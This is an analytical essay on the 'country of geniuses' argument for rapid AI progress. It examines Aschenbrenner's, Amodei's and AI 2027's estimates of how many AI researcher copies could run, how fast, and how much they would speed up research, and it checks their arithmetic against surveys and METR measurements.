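# Parallel Copies and Serial Speed: The "Country of Geniuses" Argument for Rapid AI Progress

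## The argument, its steps and its main versions

The "country of geniuses" argument is a forecast that progress in artificial intelligence will speed up sharply once an AI system can do the work of a top researcher. The company that built the system would own enough chips to run a great many copies of it, each faster than a person, and could put them to work on building better AI. The name comes from the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI developer Anthropic, described such a system as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a more aggressive case four months earlier in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues turned the argument into a month-by-month scenario, *AI 2027*.

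The underlying idea is much older. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than any human at intellectual work could design better machines still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Recent versions replace Good's single machine with a workforce, and most of what they add concerns its size and speed.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of roughly a short word or part of one. Developers use training compute (computing power) to build a model and inference compute to run it, and their researchers need experiment compute to test ideas for the next one. Parallel copies are instances of one model working at the same time. Serial speed is how fast a single copy gets through steps that must happen in order, relative to a person. A human-equivalent is the amount of AI work that matches one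 person working at normal human speed, so a thousand copies that each work as well as a person but ten times faster come to 10,000 human-equivalents. Those thousand copies would still finish a long chain of dependent steps sooner than 10,000 copies working at human speed.

Algorithmic progress means better methods, which give the same capability with less compute or more capability with the same compute. People in the field measure it in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. The progress multiplier is how many times faster algorithmic progress runs with AI help than without.

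### Four premises

The argument breaks down into four premises:

1. An AI system reaches the level of a top human researcher.
2. The chips that trained and serve the system can run very many copies of it, each faster than a person.
3. That much extra labour greatly speeds up research.
4. The speed-up lasts long enough to carry AI far beyond human level.

A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone may grant that the copies will exist but doubt that they would achieve much, because the pace of research depends on experiments rather than thinking. Someone else may expect a burst of progress that fades as the remaining improvements get harder to find. The claim about copies is the closest to plain arithmetic. Training a frontier model takes vastly more computing power than running one instance of it, so a company that can train one already has the hardware to run many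 copies. The claims about research depend on how discovery works, and the evidence on that is much thinner.

### Why AI research comes first

Sceptics of large effects from AI often point to robotics or laboratory biology, where physical work and living cells slow progress. Aschenbrenner replies that rapid AI progress can begin without automating those fields. An AI researcher reads papers, thinks up a question, codes an experiment, interprets the result and starts again, all on a computer. He also thinks the job is easier than its reputation suggests, because some of the biggest advances of the past decade were small changes, such as normalising the values inside a network or adding a layer's input back to its output. I think this second point supports his argument less than he wants it to.

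 A change can be simple to write down and still hard to pick out from the thousands that do nothing.

His point about hiring is stronger. No company could recruit and train 100 million people, but it can teach one instance of a model the job and then copy it. Every copy starts with everything the original has learned. The copies could also share what they are working on far more directly than colleagues can.

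Better algorithms also spread quickly. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) note that a developer can use an improved algorithm in training almost at once, while an improved chip design takes a long time to reach mass production. They and others therefore concentrate on a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms drive self-reinforcing progress while the stock of chips stays fixed.

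Partial automation would give much less. If AI takes over 70% of a job, the remaining 30% soon becomes the bottleneck, a familiar lesson from economics that Aschenbrenner accepts. He expects the last parts of the researcher's job to hold things up by a couple of years at most, and he sketches a slower schedule to allow for it:

- In 2026/27, automated engineers with blind spots speed up work by 1.5 to 2 times.
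- In 2027/28, systems that can do more than 90% of the research speed it up at least threefold.
- In 2028/29, full automation brings a tenfold speed-up or more.

Most of the acceleration in this schedule comes with the last tenth of the job. The argument therefore depends heavily on the first premise being met in full, and a system that is brilliant at most of the work but poor at the rest would not be enough. Aschenbrenner partly answers this concern by arguing that abilities develop unevenly, so by the time a system matches people at its weakest skill, it should be well ahead of them at coding and other skills that are easier to train.

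### A decade of progress in a year

Aschenbrenner estimates 100 million human-equivalents by about 2027, based on projected chip numbers and token prices. A leading lab had a few hundred researchers when he wrote, so research effort would grow by a factor of 100,000 to a million. He puts the existing trend in algorithmic progress at about half an order of magnitude a year. He expects the automated researchers to deliver ten years of progress at that rate, or five orders of magnitude (a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency), in a year or less.

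That is a tenfold acceleration from up to a million times the labour, and he calls it conservative. It does discount the extra labour heavily, so the conclusion would hold even if nearly all of that labour were wasted, as long as bottlenecks did not put a hard limit on the acceleration. But the tenfold figure is his judgement of how much acceleration would remain after the bottlenecks, and he does not derive it from the number of copies.

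To estimate the effect of 5 OOMs, he uses the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, two OpenAI models released four years apart, which he likens to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He argues that a second jump of that size, starting from the level of an expert researcher, would produce superintelligence, AI vastly smarter than any human. This is the loosest step in his chapter, because the earlier jump ended well within the human range and the comparison with schoolchildren gives no way to measure a similar jump above it. He considers an overnight explosion implausible and expects the move from automated researchers to superintelligence to take about a year, perhaps only months and at most a few years.

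In *AI 2027* the first premise becomes true in stages. A fictional company, OpenBrain, automates coding first. Its best human scientists stay useful for some months because it is harder to train AIs to judge which experiments are worth running. The company runs 200,000 copies of its automated coder in March 2027 and 300,000 copies of a better-than-human researcher in September. These numbers are far smaller than Aschenbrenner's, although the copies run at about 30 times human speed in March and about 50 times in September. The table compares the story's dates with Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast for the same milestones, which assumes that the automated coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute stops growing.

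| Milestone | What the system can do | Date in the scenario | Median forecast (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Matches the best human coder on AI research tasks, faster and in many copies | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the same for the whole of an AI researcher's job | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Far surpasses the best human AI researchers | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
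| Artificial superintelligence | Far surpasses the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

The whole transition takes nine months in the story and about a year in the median forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long each step would take human researchers without AI, then shorten that time according to how much they expect AI to speed up the work. Their human-only estimate for the last step is 95 years, with an 80% interval of 2.4 to a million years. With an interval that wide, the true figure is close to unknown, so "about a year" is best read as the middle of a very wide range. In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

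The starting date is a separate matter, and it has moved repeatedly. A note from November 2025 explains that 2027 was the most likely year when the scenario came out, while its authors' median dates were somewhat later. A month after that note, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the same group, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. A later start does not by itself slow the passage from coder to superintelligence, but the date and the speed are connected, because the group had also lowered its estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated.

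### Science outside AI

Amodei instead takes the arrival of "powerful AI" as given and asks what it would do for the world over the following five to ten years. By powerful AI he means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker does. It can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks without supervision. It has no body, but it can direct laboratory equipment and people. The hardware that trained it can run millions of instances, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the instances can work separately or together. Because this definition already contains the first two premises, the essay is not evidence for either of them, and it is of interest here for what Amodei concludes about the third.

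He rejects the idea that such a system would transform the world in seconds or days, and also the idea that it would add very little. Economists speak of the marginal returns to labour or capital: an air force short of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei wants to ask the same about intelligence, and he lists five things that can run short when intelligence is plentiful:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, hardware takes time to build, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before.
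- Data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so even an enormously powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than today's computers.
- Constraints from humans. Clinical trials have legal requirements, people change their habits slowly, and a well-behaved AI would not break laws or harm people to get round them.
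- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable.

Several of these limits ease with time. An AI might find a way to learn from cell cultures what now takes animal experiments, or help to build a bigger particle accelerator. Amodei therefore expects the limits to constrain AI heavily at first and less later, although the laws of physics won't change. The list also helps to explain why Aschenbrenner starts with AI research. It needs no cell cultures or clinical trials, so it avoids much of what slows biology down, but its experiments still take time and chips.

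Biology is Amodei's main example. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure living systems or intervene in them, drives more than half of the field's progress. He believes that many more talented researchers could increase the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could have been made earlier. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune mechanism behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to adapt it for general use. Major discoveries also often come from small, neglected projects, and most don't depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them at once.

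The CRISPR case is suggestive, but hindsight makes it look like stronger evidence than it is, because we see the clue that led somewhere and none of the equally promising ones that did not. Still, the case shows that the delay was not only due to waiting for one slow experiment to finish.

From the tenfold figure, Amodei concludes that biology and medicine could make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. He is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in that time but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one, even though both require a rate at least 100 times the normal one. His reason is that experiments and equipment need a certain number of rounds, each with its own delay, and a single year is too short for them however many run side by side.

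Amodei's essay discusses AI improving itself, which is central to Aschenbrenner's argument, only in a footnote. Amodei thinks powerful AI will probably help to build still more powerful AI, but he expects the effect to be smaller than readers might imagine, because the returns to intelligence diminish. He allows that AI would keep getting smarter quickly, but argues that other factors would eventually limit what the extra intelligence could do, and that those factors matter most for the speed of science outside AI. One can accept the footnote and still believe in a software intelligence explosion, while expecting it to speed up fields such as medicine less than the pace of AI improvement suggests.

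### Amodei's later essays

Amodei turns to risk in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), but he repeats the 2024 definition almost word for word and still expects something like a century of progress in a decade. He asks readers to imagine themselves as a national security adviser when a country of 50 million people appears in about 2027, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He offers the 50 million as an illustration, without a calculation. He is equally imprecise about speed, writing in a single sentence both that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans" and that the country takes ten cognitive actions for each of ours.

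Amodei has moved self-improvement from a footnote into his main argument. He now writes that AI is already substantially accelerating Anthropic's work on its next models, and that a generation of AI able to build its successor autonomously may be one or two years away. He worries that whoever leads at that point could extend the lead until nobody can catch up. The emphasis has changed partly because his subject has, since a feedback loop in AI development matters more to a contest between states than to the timing of a cancer drug. The new emphasis also brings his argument much closer to Aschenbrenner's.

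In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a country of geniuses is likely if the scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with more computing power, hold for another year or two. AI was already writing most of the code at the major AI companies. This is evidence for the first premise, at least for engineering. It is weaker evidence for the third, because a lab can have AI write all of its code and still spend most of its time waiting for experiments to finish.

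## How many copies could run, and how fast

The figure of 100 million human-equivalents comes from a short calculation in a footnote in *From AGI to Superintelligence*. The calculation uses the A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, as its unit.

1. By 2027 a leading developer has tens of millions of A100-equivalents. The later steps only work out if this means about 30 million.
2. Each costs about $1 an hour, so the whole fleet costs $30 million an hour.
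3. OpenAI charged $0.03 per 1,000 tokens for its model GPT-4 Turbo. A dollar therefore buys about 33,000 tokens, and $30 million buys about a trillion.
4. A person thinks at roughly 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. A trillion divided by 6,000 is 167 million, which Aschenbrenner rounds up to 200 million human-equivalents.
5. Keeping half the chips for experiments leaves about 100 million (83 million without the rounding).

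The same fleet would write 24 trillion tokens a day, close to the roughly 30 trillion in a public archive of the web. Aschenbrenner adds that the exact numbers don't matter much, because he only wants to show that a huge workforce is plausible. The estimate is fairly robust for that purpose. If it were a thousand times too high, a lab of a few hundred people would still gain more than 80,000 workers.

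### Which assumptions carry the result

Aschenbrenner's guess about the size of the fleet looks reasonable, and it is the easiest input to check. Thirty million chips at $1 an hour each cost about $260 billion a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is almost $40 billion a year, less than a sixth of the assumed budget. If spending keeps growing fourfold a year, it will reach $260 billion around the end of 2027. Newer chips do more work per dollar than an A100, so Anthropic could have the equivalent computing power before then. The big developers also have room to take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of working AI compute at the end of 2025, and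 that the five best-resourced developers together probably had less than half.

The estimate based on token prices is less reliable. He estimates how much a chip can produce from what OpenAI charged customers, which gives about nine tokens a second for each A100. Prices normally include some profit, so the chips may well have produced more than that.

Aschenbrenner also assumes that the best model of 2027 will cost about as much per token as the best model of 2024, although it will be far more capable. He defends this with the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how large a model should be for a given training budget. Under these laws, the cost of running a model grows with the square root of its training compute. If effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, grows 10,000-fold, each token becomes 100 times more expensive to produce. But about half of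 the growth (in orders of magnitude) comes from better algorithms, and if those also make the model 100 times cheaper to run, the two effects cancel. He concedes that savings in training often, but not always, carry over to running costs. He also notes that, when he wrote, GPT-4 cost less to use than the much weaker GPT-3 had at its release.

The weakest input is the estimate that humans think at 100 tokens a minute. He asks readers to consider their own internal monologue and calls the figure a rough order of magnitude. In a 2023 forecast of large models in 2030, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt put human thought at 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens. Using 500 tokens instead of 100 cuts the 83 million to about 17 million.

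Steinhardt also used a different method, starting from the chips a company used to train a model. Training GPT-3 took enough computation to run the model for about 900 billion tokens, or about 3,400 years of thinking at his human rate. The company could therefore have run 3,400 copies at human speed for a year. For a 2030 model, he forecast 1.8 million years of work, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. At Aschenbrenner's slower rate of human thought, the same tokens would count as about 9 million years. After this adjustment, the two forecasts are roughly a factor of ten apart, partly because Steinhardt counts only the compute of one training run, while Aschenbrenner counts half of all the compute the company owns.

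### Trading copies for speed

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so adding copies does not speed up a single chain of reasoning. A developer can speed it up by splitting the arithmetic for each token across more chips. This uses the chips less efficiently, because they have to pass intermediate results to each other, which takes up a larger share of their time as each chip's piece of the arithmetic gets smaller.

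Steinhardt estimated that a developer can replace k³ parallel copies with a single copy that runs k² times faster, which reduces total output by a factor of k. With k = 5, one copy running 25 times faster replaces 125 copies, and the chips produce a fifth as many tokens as before.

Aschenbrenner applies the rule with k at about 5. He assumes the copies start at 5 times human speed, which by his measure is roughly GPT-4's speed at release, and concludes that the company could run about 1 million copies at about 100 times human speed. He seems to have divided 100 million by 125 to get 800,000 copies, multiplied the starting speed of 5 by 25 to get 125, and rounded both results.

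But the 100 million figure is the equivalent number of people working at normal speed. A copy that already runs at 5 times human speed does the work of five people, so there are only 20 million copies to trade for more speed.

| | Copies | Speed relative to a person | Human-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trade | 20 million | 5 times | 100 million |
| After the trade, by Steinhardt's rule | 160,000 | 125 times | 20 million |
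| After the trade, as Aschenbrenner has it | 1 million | 100 times | 100 million |

His version keeps all 100 million human-equivalents, as if running the copies faster did not reduce their total output. The correct headcount is about a sixth of his. He also overstates how much faster the copies could run. He reports that trading copies for speed works in theory for k of 100 or more, which would mean copies running 10,000 times faster. Steinhardt made that claim about k², so he meant a speed-up of at least 100 times, with k about 10. Neither mistake weakens the general argument much, since 160,000 researchers who each do four months of thinking in a day would still be an extraordinary workforce.

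Later in the same chapter, Aschenbrenner expects 100 million automated researchers, each working at 100 times human speed, not long after automation begins. That is 10 billion human-equivalents, a hundred times what his footnote yields. The difference has to come from better algorithms, and he points out that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, released a year after the original GPT-4, ran about ten times faster with similar scores on reasoning tests. His forecast may turn out to be right, but it assumes that the automated researchers quickly find large efficiency gains, so it can't also be evidence for how many of them there are to begin with.

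### Token speed and task speed

*AI 2027* estimates a much smaller workforce than Aschenbrenner does, on a fleet of about the same size. Kokotajlo and Lifland give their fictional company 10 million H100-equivalents in 2027. An H100 does roughly three times the work of an A100, so this is close to Aschenbrenner's 30 million A100-equivalents. They estimate that 5% of the fleet, set aside for AI researchers, could run 200,000 copies, each writing about 400 tokens a second. They treat these copies as equivalent to 50,000 agents finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best humans, or 1.5 million human-equivalents.

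Aschenbrenner's method gives a much higher estimate for the same 200,000 copies. Each copy generates 400 tokens a second, or 24,000 a minute. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, each copy is equivalent to 240 people, and all the copies together are equivalent to 48 million, 32 times the previous estimate.

Aschenbrenner measures speed in tokens, while Kokotajlo and Lifland measure it by finished work. Kokotajlo and Lifland specify that "30 times faster" means a task takes a thirtieth of the time, however fast the system writes or thinks. A system that writes very quickly can still take a while to finish, because it reads files, discards drafts, checks its output and follows ideas that go nowhere. A job that takes a person eight hours takes 48,000 tokens by Aschenbrenner's measure and about 1.5 million by the numbers in *AI 2027*. Neither figure comes from timing AI systems on research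 tasks. The second follows from other guesses, about the size of the model and the delays in running it, but it at least allows for the possibility that a model's tokens achieve less than a person's thoughts.

The choice matters even more for serial speed. The fast copies in the table above write at 125 times the human rate. If they need 32 tokens for every token a person would need, they finish their work only about four times faster than the person. The 20 million slower copies would work at about a sixth of human speed. On these numbers, a developer would have to give up most of its copies to get researchers who are faster than the people they replace. The copies would finish sooner if the extra tokens came from several parallel attempts, which use more compute but don't take longer.

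The *AI 2027* conversion has a similar problem. It turns 200,000 copies into 50,000 agents working at 30 times human speed, so each agent pools four copies, and a single copy does the work of 7.5 people. Reaching the 30-fold speed therefore requires four copies to share one task without loss, which is easy for some work and impossible for a chain of steps where each needs the result of the last. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the company might also have a small number of specialised chips that reach about 2,000 tokens a second. A single copy on such a chip would come close to 40 times human speed, if the work it finishes increases in proportion to the tokens it produces.

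### If the first AI researcher is expensive to run

*AI 2027* also uses the 30-fold figures to define its milestones. A system counts as a superhuman coder only if 5% of the company's compute can run 30 times as many agents as the company has human researchers, each working 30 times faster than the company's best coder. This definition excludes an equally skilled system that needs much more compute, a case that many people now consider likely.

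Models do better on hard problems when they reason at length before answering, or make many attempts and pick the best, so their ability depends partly on how much a user spends on each task. The first system to match a top researcher may do so only at its most expensive setting, using millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Its developer would then have far fewer researchers than the number given in the footnote.

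The table shows how the number of copies changes if half of Aschenbrenner's fleet produces 500 billion tokens an hour, at his price of $0.03 per 1,000 tokens.

| Tokens for an hour of human work | Human-equivalents | Cost of that hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 (Aschenbrenner) | 83 million | $0.18 |
| 30,000 (Steinhardt's rate of thought) | 17 million | $0.90 |
| 192,000 (implied by Kokotajlo and Lifland) | 2.6 million | $5.80 |
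| 6 million (a thousand times Aschenbrenner's figure) | 83,000 | $180 |

A price of eighteen cents an hour for one of the best AI researchers in the world is a reason to doubt the first row. Aschenbrenner anticipated this objection and replies that his calculation already allows for longer reasoning, because it assumes 100 tokens a minute for each human-equivalent. That works only if a model can do in 100 tokens what a person does in a minute, which is the point in dispute.

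Still, this objection would reduce the fleet to a few hundred human-equivalents only if each hour of human work took more than a billion tokens and cost around $50,000. The speed advantage could disappear at a much lower token count. At 400 tokens a second, a single chain of 6 million tokens takes more than four hours, so a copy that needed that many for an hour's work would be slower than a person. The company would then have tens of thousands of human-equivalents but no advantage in serial speed.

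*Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* points out that the more compute a model takes to train, the more copies that same compute can run. According to a note in the essay, however, its title may be a bad summary if extra inference compute keeps making models much more capable. In that case, a developer might do better to use its compute on fewer, more thorough lines of thought.

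The main reply is that running costs fall quickly. Aschenbrenner cites a nearly 1,000-fold drop in two years in the cost of reaching a given score on MATH, a set of competition problems. If the cost of automated research fell as fast, even a very expensive first system would be cheap to run within a couple of years. Costs probably fall faster for competition problems than they would for research, though, because competition problems have short, checkable answers that suit the training of small models, and much of a researcher's work doesn't.

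A newer estimate is lower. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold (November 2026). This implies that the same compute could do about 1.8 times as much agent work. That gain differs from the fall in the price of a fixed score, which also reflects smaller models becoming able to do what only large ones could do before. Suppose the first AI researcher costs 100 times too much to run in large numbers. The resulting shortage would last two years if costs fell tenfold each year, about three if capacity grew 4.6-fold a year, and about eight if the stock of chips were fixed and the work done per chip grew 1.8-fold a year.

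The eight-year case is too pessimistic if the first copies are competent, since cutting their own running costs would be an obvious task for them. But it does mean that millions of researcher-level AIs could arrive later than the first one, perhaps by years, whereas Aschenbrenner assumes in his arithmetic that they arrive together.

### How much compute goes to AI researchers today

Both forecasts have to guess what share of its chips a developer would give to AI researchers. Aschenbrenner says half and *AI 2027* says 5%. Since September 2026, these guesses can be compared with a real snapshot of how Anthropic divides its compute, which the company published in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Between 13 and 20 July, AI-driven research and development took about 12% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and safety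 work took about 6% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). Anthropic chose this measure partly because compute is among the easiest inputs to AI research for outsiders to verify (Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

The 12% is a share of the research budget, whereas the forecasts give shares of total compute. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). If research took two thirds, AI-driven research took about 8% of the total. That is much closer to the 5% in *AI 2027* than to Aschenbrenner's half, although a company would have good reason to raise the share once its AI researchers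 became better than its human ones.

8% of that bill is about $160,000 an hour. At Aschenbrenner's prices, this would buy enough tokens for about 900,000 human-equivalents. At the 192,000 tokens an hour implied by Kokotajlo and Lifland, it would buy enough for about 28,000. Both figures are probably too high, because spending on AI-driven research may cover the experiments that agents launch as well as their tokens. Neither is a count of top researchers, since the first premise does not hold yet. But even the lower figure suggests that one company already has enough compute to run a very large research staff once a model is good enough to do the work.

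The number of copies that run will also depend on policy. EconoTimes reports that one use Anthropic discussed for its figures was limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents. Under such a limit, a company could own enough chips for millions of automated researchers but run only a fraction of them.

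## How much faster research goes with more and faster researchers

Two workforces with the same number of human-equivalents can get very different amounts of research done, depending on whether they consist of many copies or fewer, faster ones. Nobody can interpret a result before the experiment has finished, or sensibly choose the next experiment before interpreting the last result. A faster worker gets through each of these steps sooner. Extra workers help only where a step splits into separate jobs, and they lose some of their time to coordination and duplicated effort. Because of this loss, called the parallelisation penalty, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles research output.

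Copies of one model probably also share blind spots, so a thousand of them could review a flawed experiment and all approve it. Human colleagues differ in training and habits, so one often notices what another has missed.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compares a tenfold speed-up to a time warp in which a researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. A team of ten doesn't get ten times as much done as one person, and Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could match the time warp.

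### When only part of the work speeds up

Even a very fast researcher has to wait for experiments. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall speedup when only part of a job gets faster. If a share p of the work goes s times faster and the rest goes at the same speed as before, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster.

Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, five for coding and five for running experiments, discussing results and deciding what to do next. An AI that codes 100 times faster cuts the coding to 0.05 days. The cycle then takes 5.05 days, so research goes 1.98 times as fast. Infinitely fast coding would only raise that to 2 times.

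Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions, but a company that could produce code with almost no effort would reorganise its work. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster, and forecast that this would make algorithmic progress five times faster. Without any reorganisation, coding would initially have to take up 81% of the research cycle to give that result.

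Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the biggest gain to come from concentrating chips on fewer projects. A company now spreads its chips over many projects, because a team that had all of them would leave them idle while it wrote code. Giving the best team all the chips instead of a fifth might make it only 1.5 times faster. With near-instant coding, the team could start each experiment soon after the last one ended, and might go five times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that being able to concentrate chips would alone speed up research by 1.5 to 3 times. They also expect smaller gains from shrinking experiments, catching bugs before a run and testing more variables at once. They multiply these gains, deduct a little for lost diversity, and get a speedup of 5.8 times, which they lower to 5.

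### Rebuilding the estimate in *AI 2027*

Their superhuman AI researcher also chooses and interprets the experiments. It keeps the coder's thirtyfold advantages in speed and numbers, and every copy is as good as the company's best researcher. Their main estimate adds these advantages one at a time.

| Change | Effect on algorithmic progress (90% interval where given) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 30 times the speed | 7x | Poll of six AI safety researchers, adjusted |
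| 30 times as many researchers | 3x (1.5 to 6) | The forecasters' own brainstorming |
| Everyone as good as the best | 2.5x (1.25 to 5) | Survey of eight people |
| Less diversity | 0.25x to 0.95x | A guess |
| All together | 26x (8 to 139) | Simulation combining the rows above |

The figure in the first row is well below 30 because the stock of chips stays the same. Someone who works 30 times faster has a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thinking. The median answer from the six researchers polled was that having only a tenth of their compute would slow them to 0.6 of their current pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 0.4, because they thought frontier research needs more compute, and extrapolated to 0.22 for a thirtieth of the compute. Thirty times 0.22 is 6.6, or about 7.

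This adjustment makes a large difference. Extending the poll's median to a thirtyfold cut with a constant exponent gives 14x. The individual answers ranged from 0.2 to 1, which would give anything from about 3x to the full 30x.

For the second row, they asked what extra researchers could do while chips were scarce. These researchers could watch every experiment and stop it once another was more worthwhile, or put far more thought into designing each one. They could also pursue work that needs few chips, such as theory.

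Kokotajlo and Lifland based the skill figure on answers from friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as the best person there rather than the median person. The median answer was 6.25x. A real company already has some excellent people, so they counted half of the gain in multiplicative terms, which is the square root of 6.25, or 2.5x.

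Multiplying the first three rows gives about 52x, so the loss of diversity halves the answer. The diversity row also has the least support.

### What speed is worth compared with numbers

The gains are easier to compare as powers of the increases behind them. The 7x gain from 30 times the speed is about 30 to the power 0.57, and the 3x gain from 30 times the people is about 30 to the power 0.32. With these exponents, doubling the researchers' speed increases progress by almost 50%, while doubling their number increases it by 25%. If the exponents held over a wider range, 900 times the labour would give 9x progress if it all came from extra people, 21x if it came from 30 times the people working at 30 times the speed, and 49x if it all came from extra speed.

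With the same exponents, replacing 125 copies with one that runs 25 times faster would increase research progress by about a third, even though the chips would produce fewer tokens.

Aschenbrenner's forecast requires a much smaller contribution from each extra researcher. A tenfold acceleration from a million times the research effort implies an exponent of only 1/6, so doubling the effort speeds up research by 12%. With the exponent of 0.32 that *AI 2027* implies for the number of researchers alone, a million times the effort would speed it up about 87x. His tenfold figure is cautious about the value of labour, but it depends on a huge workforce. If the workforce were a hundred times smaller because each hour of work took more tokens than he assumed, an exponent of 1/6 would give a speedup of 4.6x.

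None of the polls covered changes anywhere near a million-fold, and there is no particular reason to expect an exponent to stay constant over such a range.

### Three methods and very few respondents

Kokotajlo and Lifland checked their 26x estimate against a March 2024 survey, in which five current or former employees of frontier AI companies imagined having 30 copies of each colleague, all working 30 times faster. Their estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.5x to 20x, with a geometric mean of about 5x. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this because only about half of AI progress comes from software, then multiplied it by 2.5 to account for skill. This gave 24x, and they settled on 25x overall.

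They were surprised that the two methods agreed so closely, but both use the same 2.5, and only the first estimate is halved for the diversity lost because the copies are alike. Halving the second too would lower it to about 12x.

A third method multiplied together the gains from each way such a system would help. It gave 417x, with an interval from 130 to 1,900, and they set it aside because it felt too high. Similarly, the five employees' separate estimates for each kind of help multiplied to about 14x, almost three times their direct answer. The gains probably overlap, since a company that already stops bad experiments early has less to gain from debugging them. Rejecting 417x was reasonable, but the 5x for the superhuman coder comes from the same kind of multiplication, and Kokotajlo and Lifland accept this as a reason to lower it.

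The largest sample was an informal Twitter poll with 185 responses. It asked about having ten times more compute, and the median answer was a speed-up between 1.2x and 2x. It gave no direct estimate of the effect of having less compute. It is fair to treat 25x as an informed guess that could be several times too high or too low.

### Faster engineering and slower overall progress

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In an early-2025 trial by the AI evaluation organisation METR, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. A follow-up found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR (2026) considers this a likely lower bound because the study lacked the tasks that developers expected AI to help with most.

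Doing tasks faster also doesn't increase the value of the work by the same amount. METR (2026) asked AI users about speed and value separately, since people with AI take on extra tasks that it does quickly but that nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing. Ryan Greenblatt (2026) makes the same distinction in *My picture of the present in AI*. He thinks engineers' current work might take 3 to 20 times longer without AI, but he prefers to ask how much of a speedup they would need in exchange for giving up the AI tools. His estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic was 1.6x at the start of April 2026, up from 1.4x in January.

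He put the effect on overall AI progress at only 1.15x to 1.2x. Engineering is just part of the labour, which also needs compute for experiments. Algorithmic progress makes up perhaps 60% to 80% of all progress, with the rest coming from more training compute and data.

By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much this sped up research. He assumed that coding had taken half of a researcher's time and that research output rises with the square root of the code produced, so eight times the code means 2.8 times the output per researcher. After accounting for the role of compute, he estimated a 1.77x speed-up for research and development as a whole.

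The eightfold rise in code output is hard to reconcile with a strict bottleneck. If half of the job were coding and every piece of code needed its usual amount of other work, code output could at most double, as in the Amdahl example. Either researchers have found ways around the bottleneck or much of the new code is padding, and Kwa considers both possibilities. If AI writes about 1.8 times as many lines for the same function, his estimate per researcher falls to around 2x. He settles on roughly 2.5x, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

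### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis.

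The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, and it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

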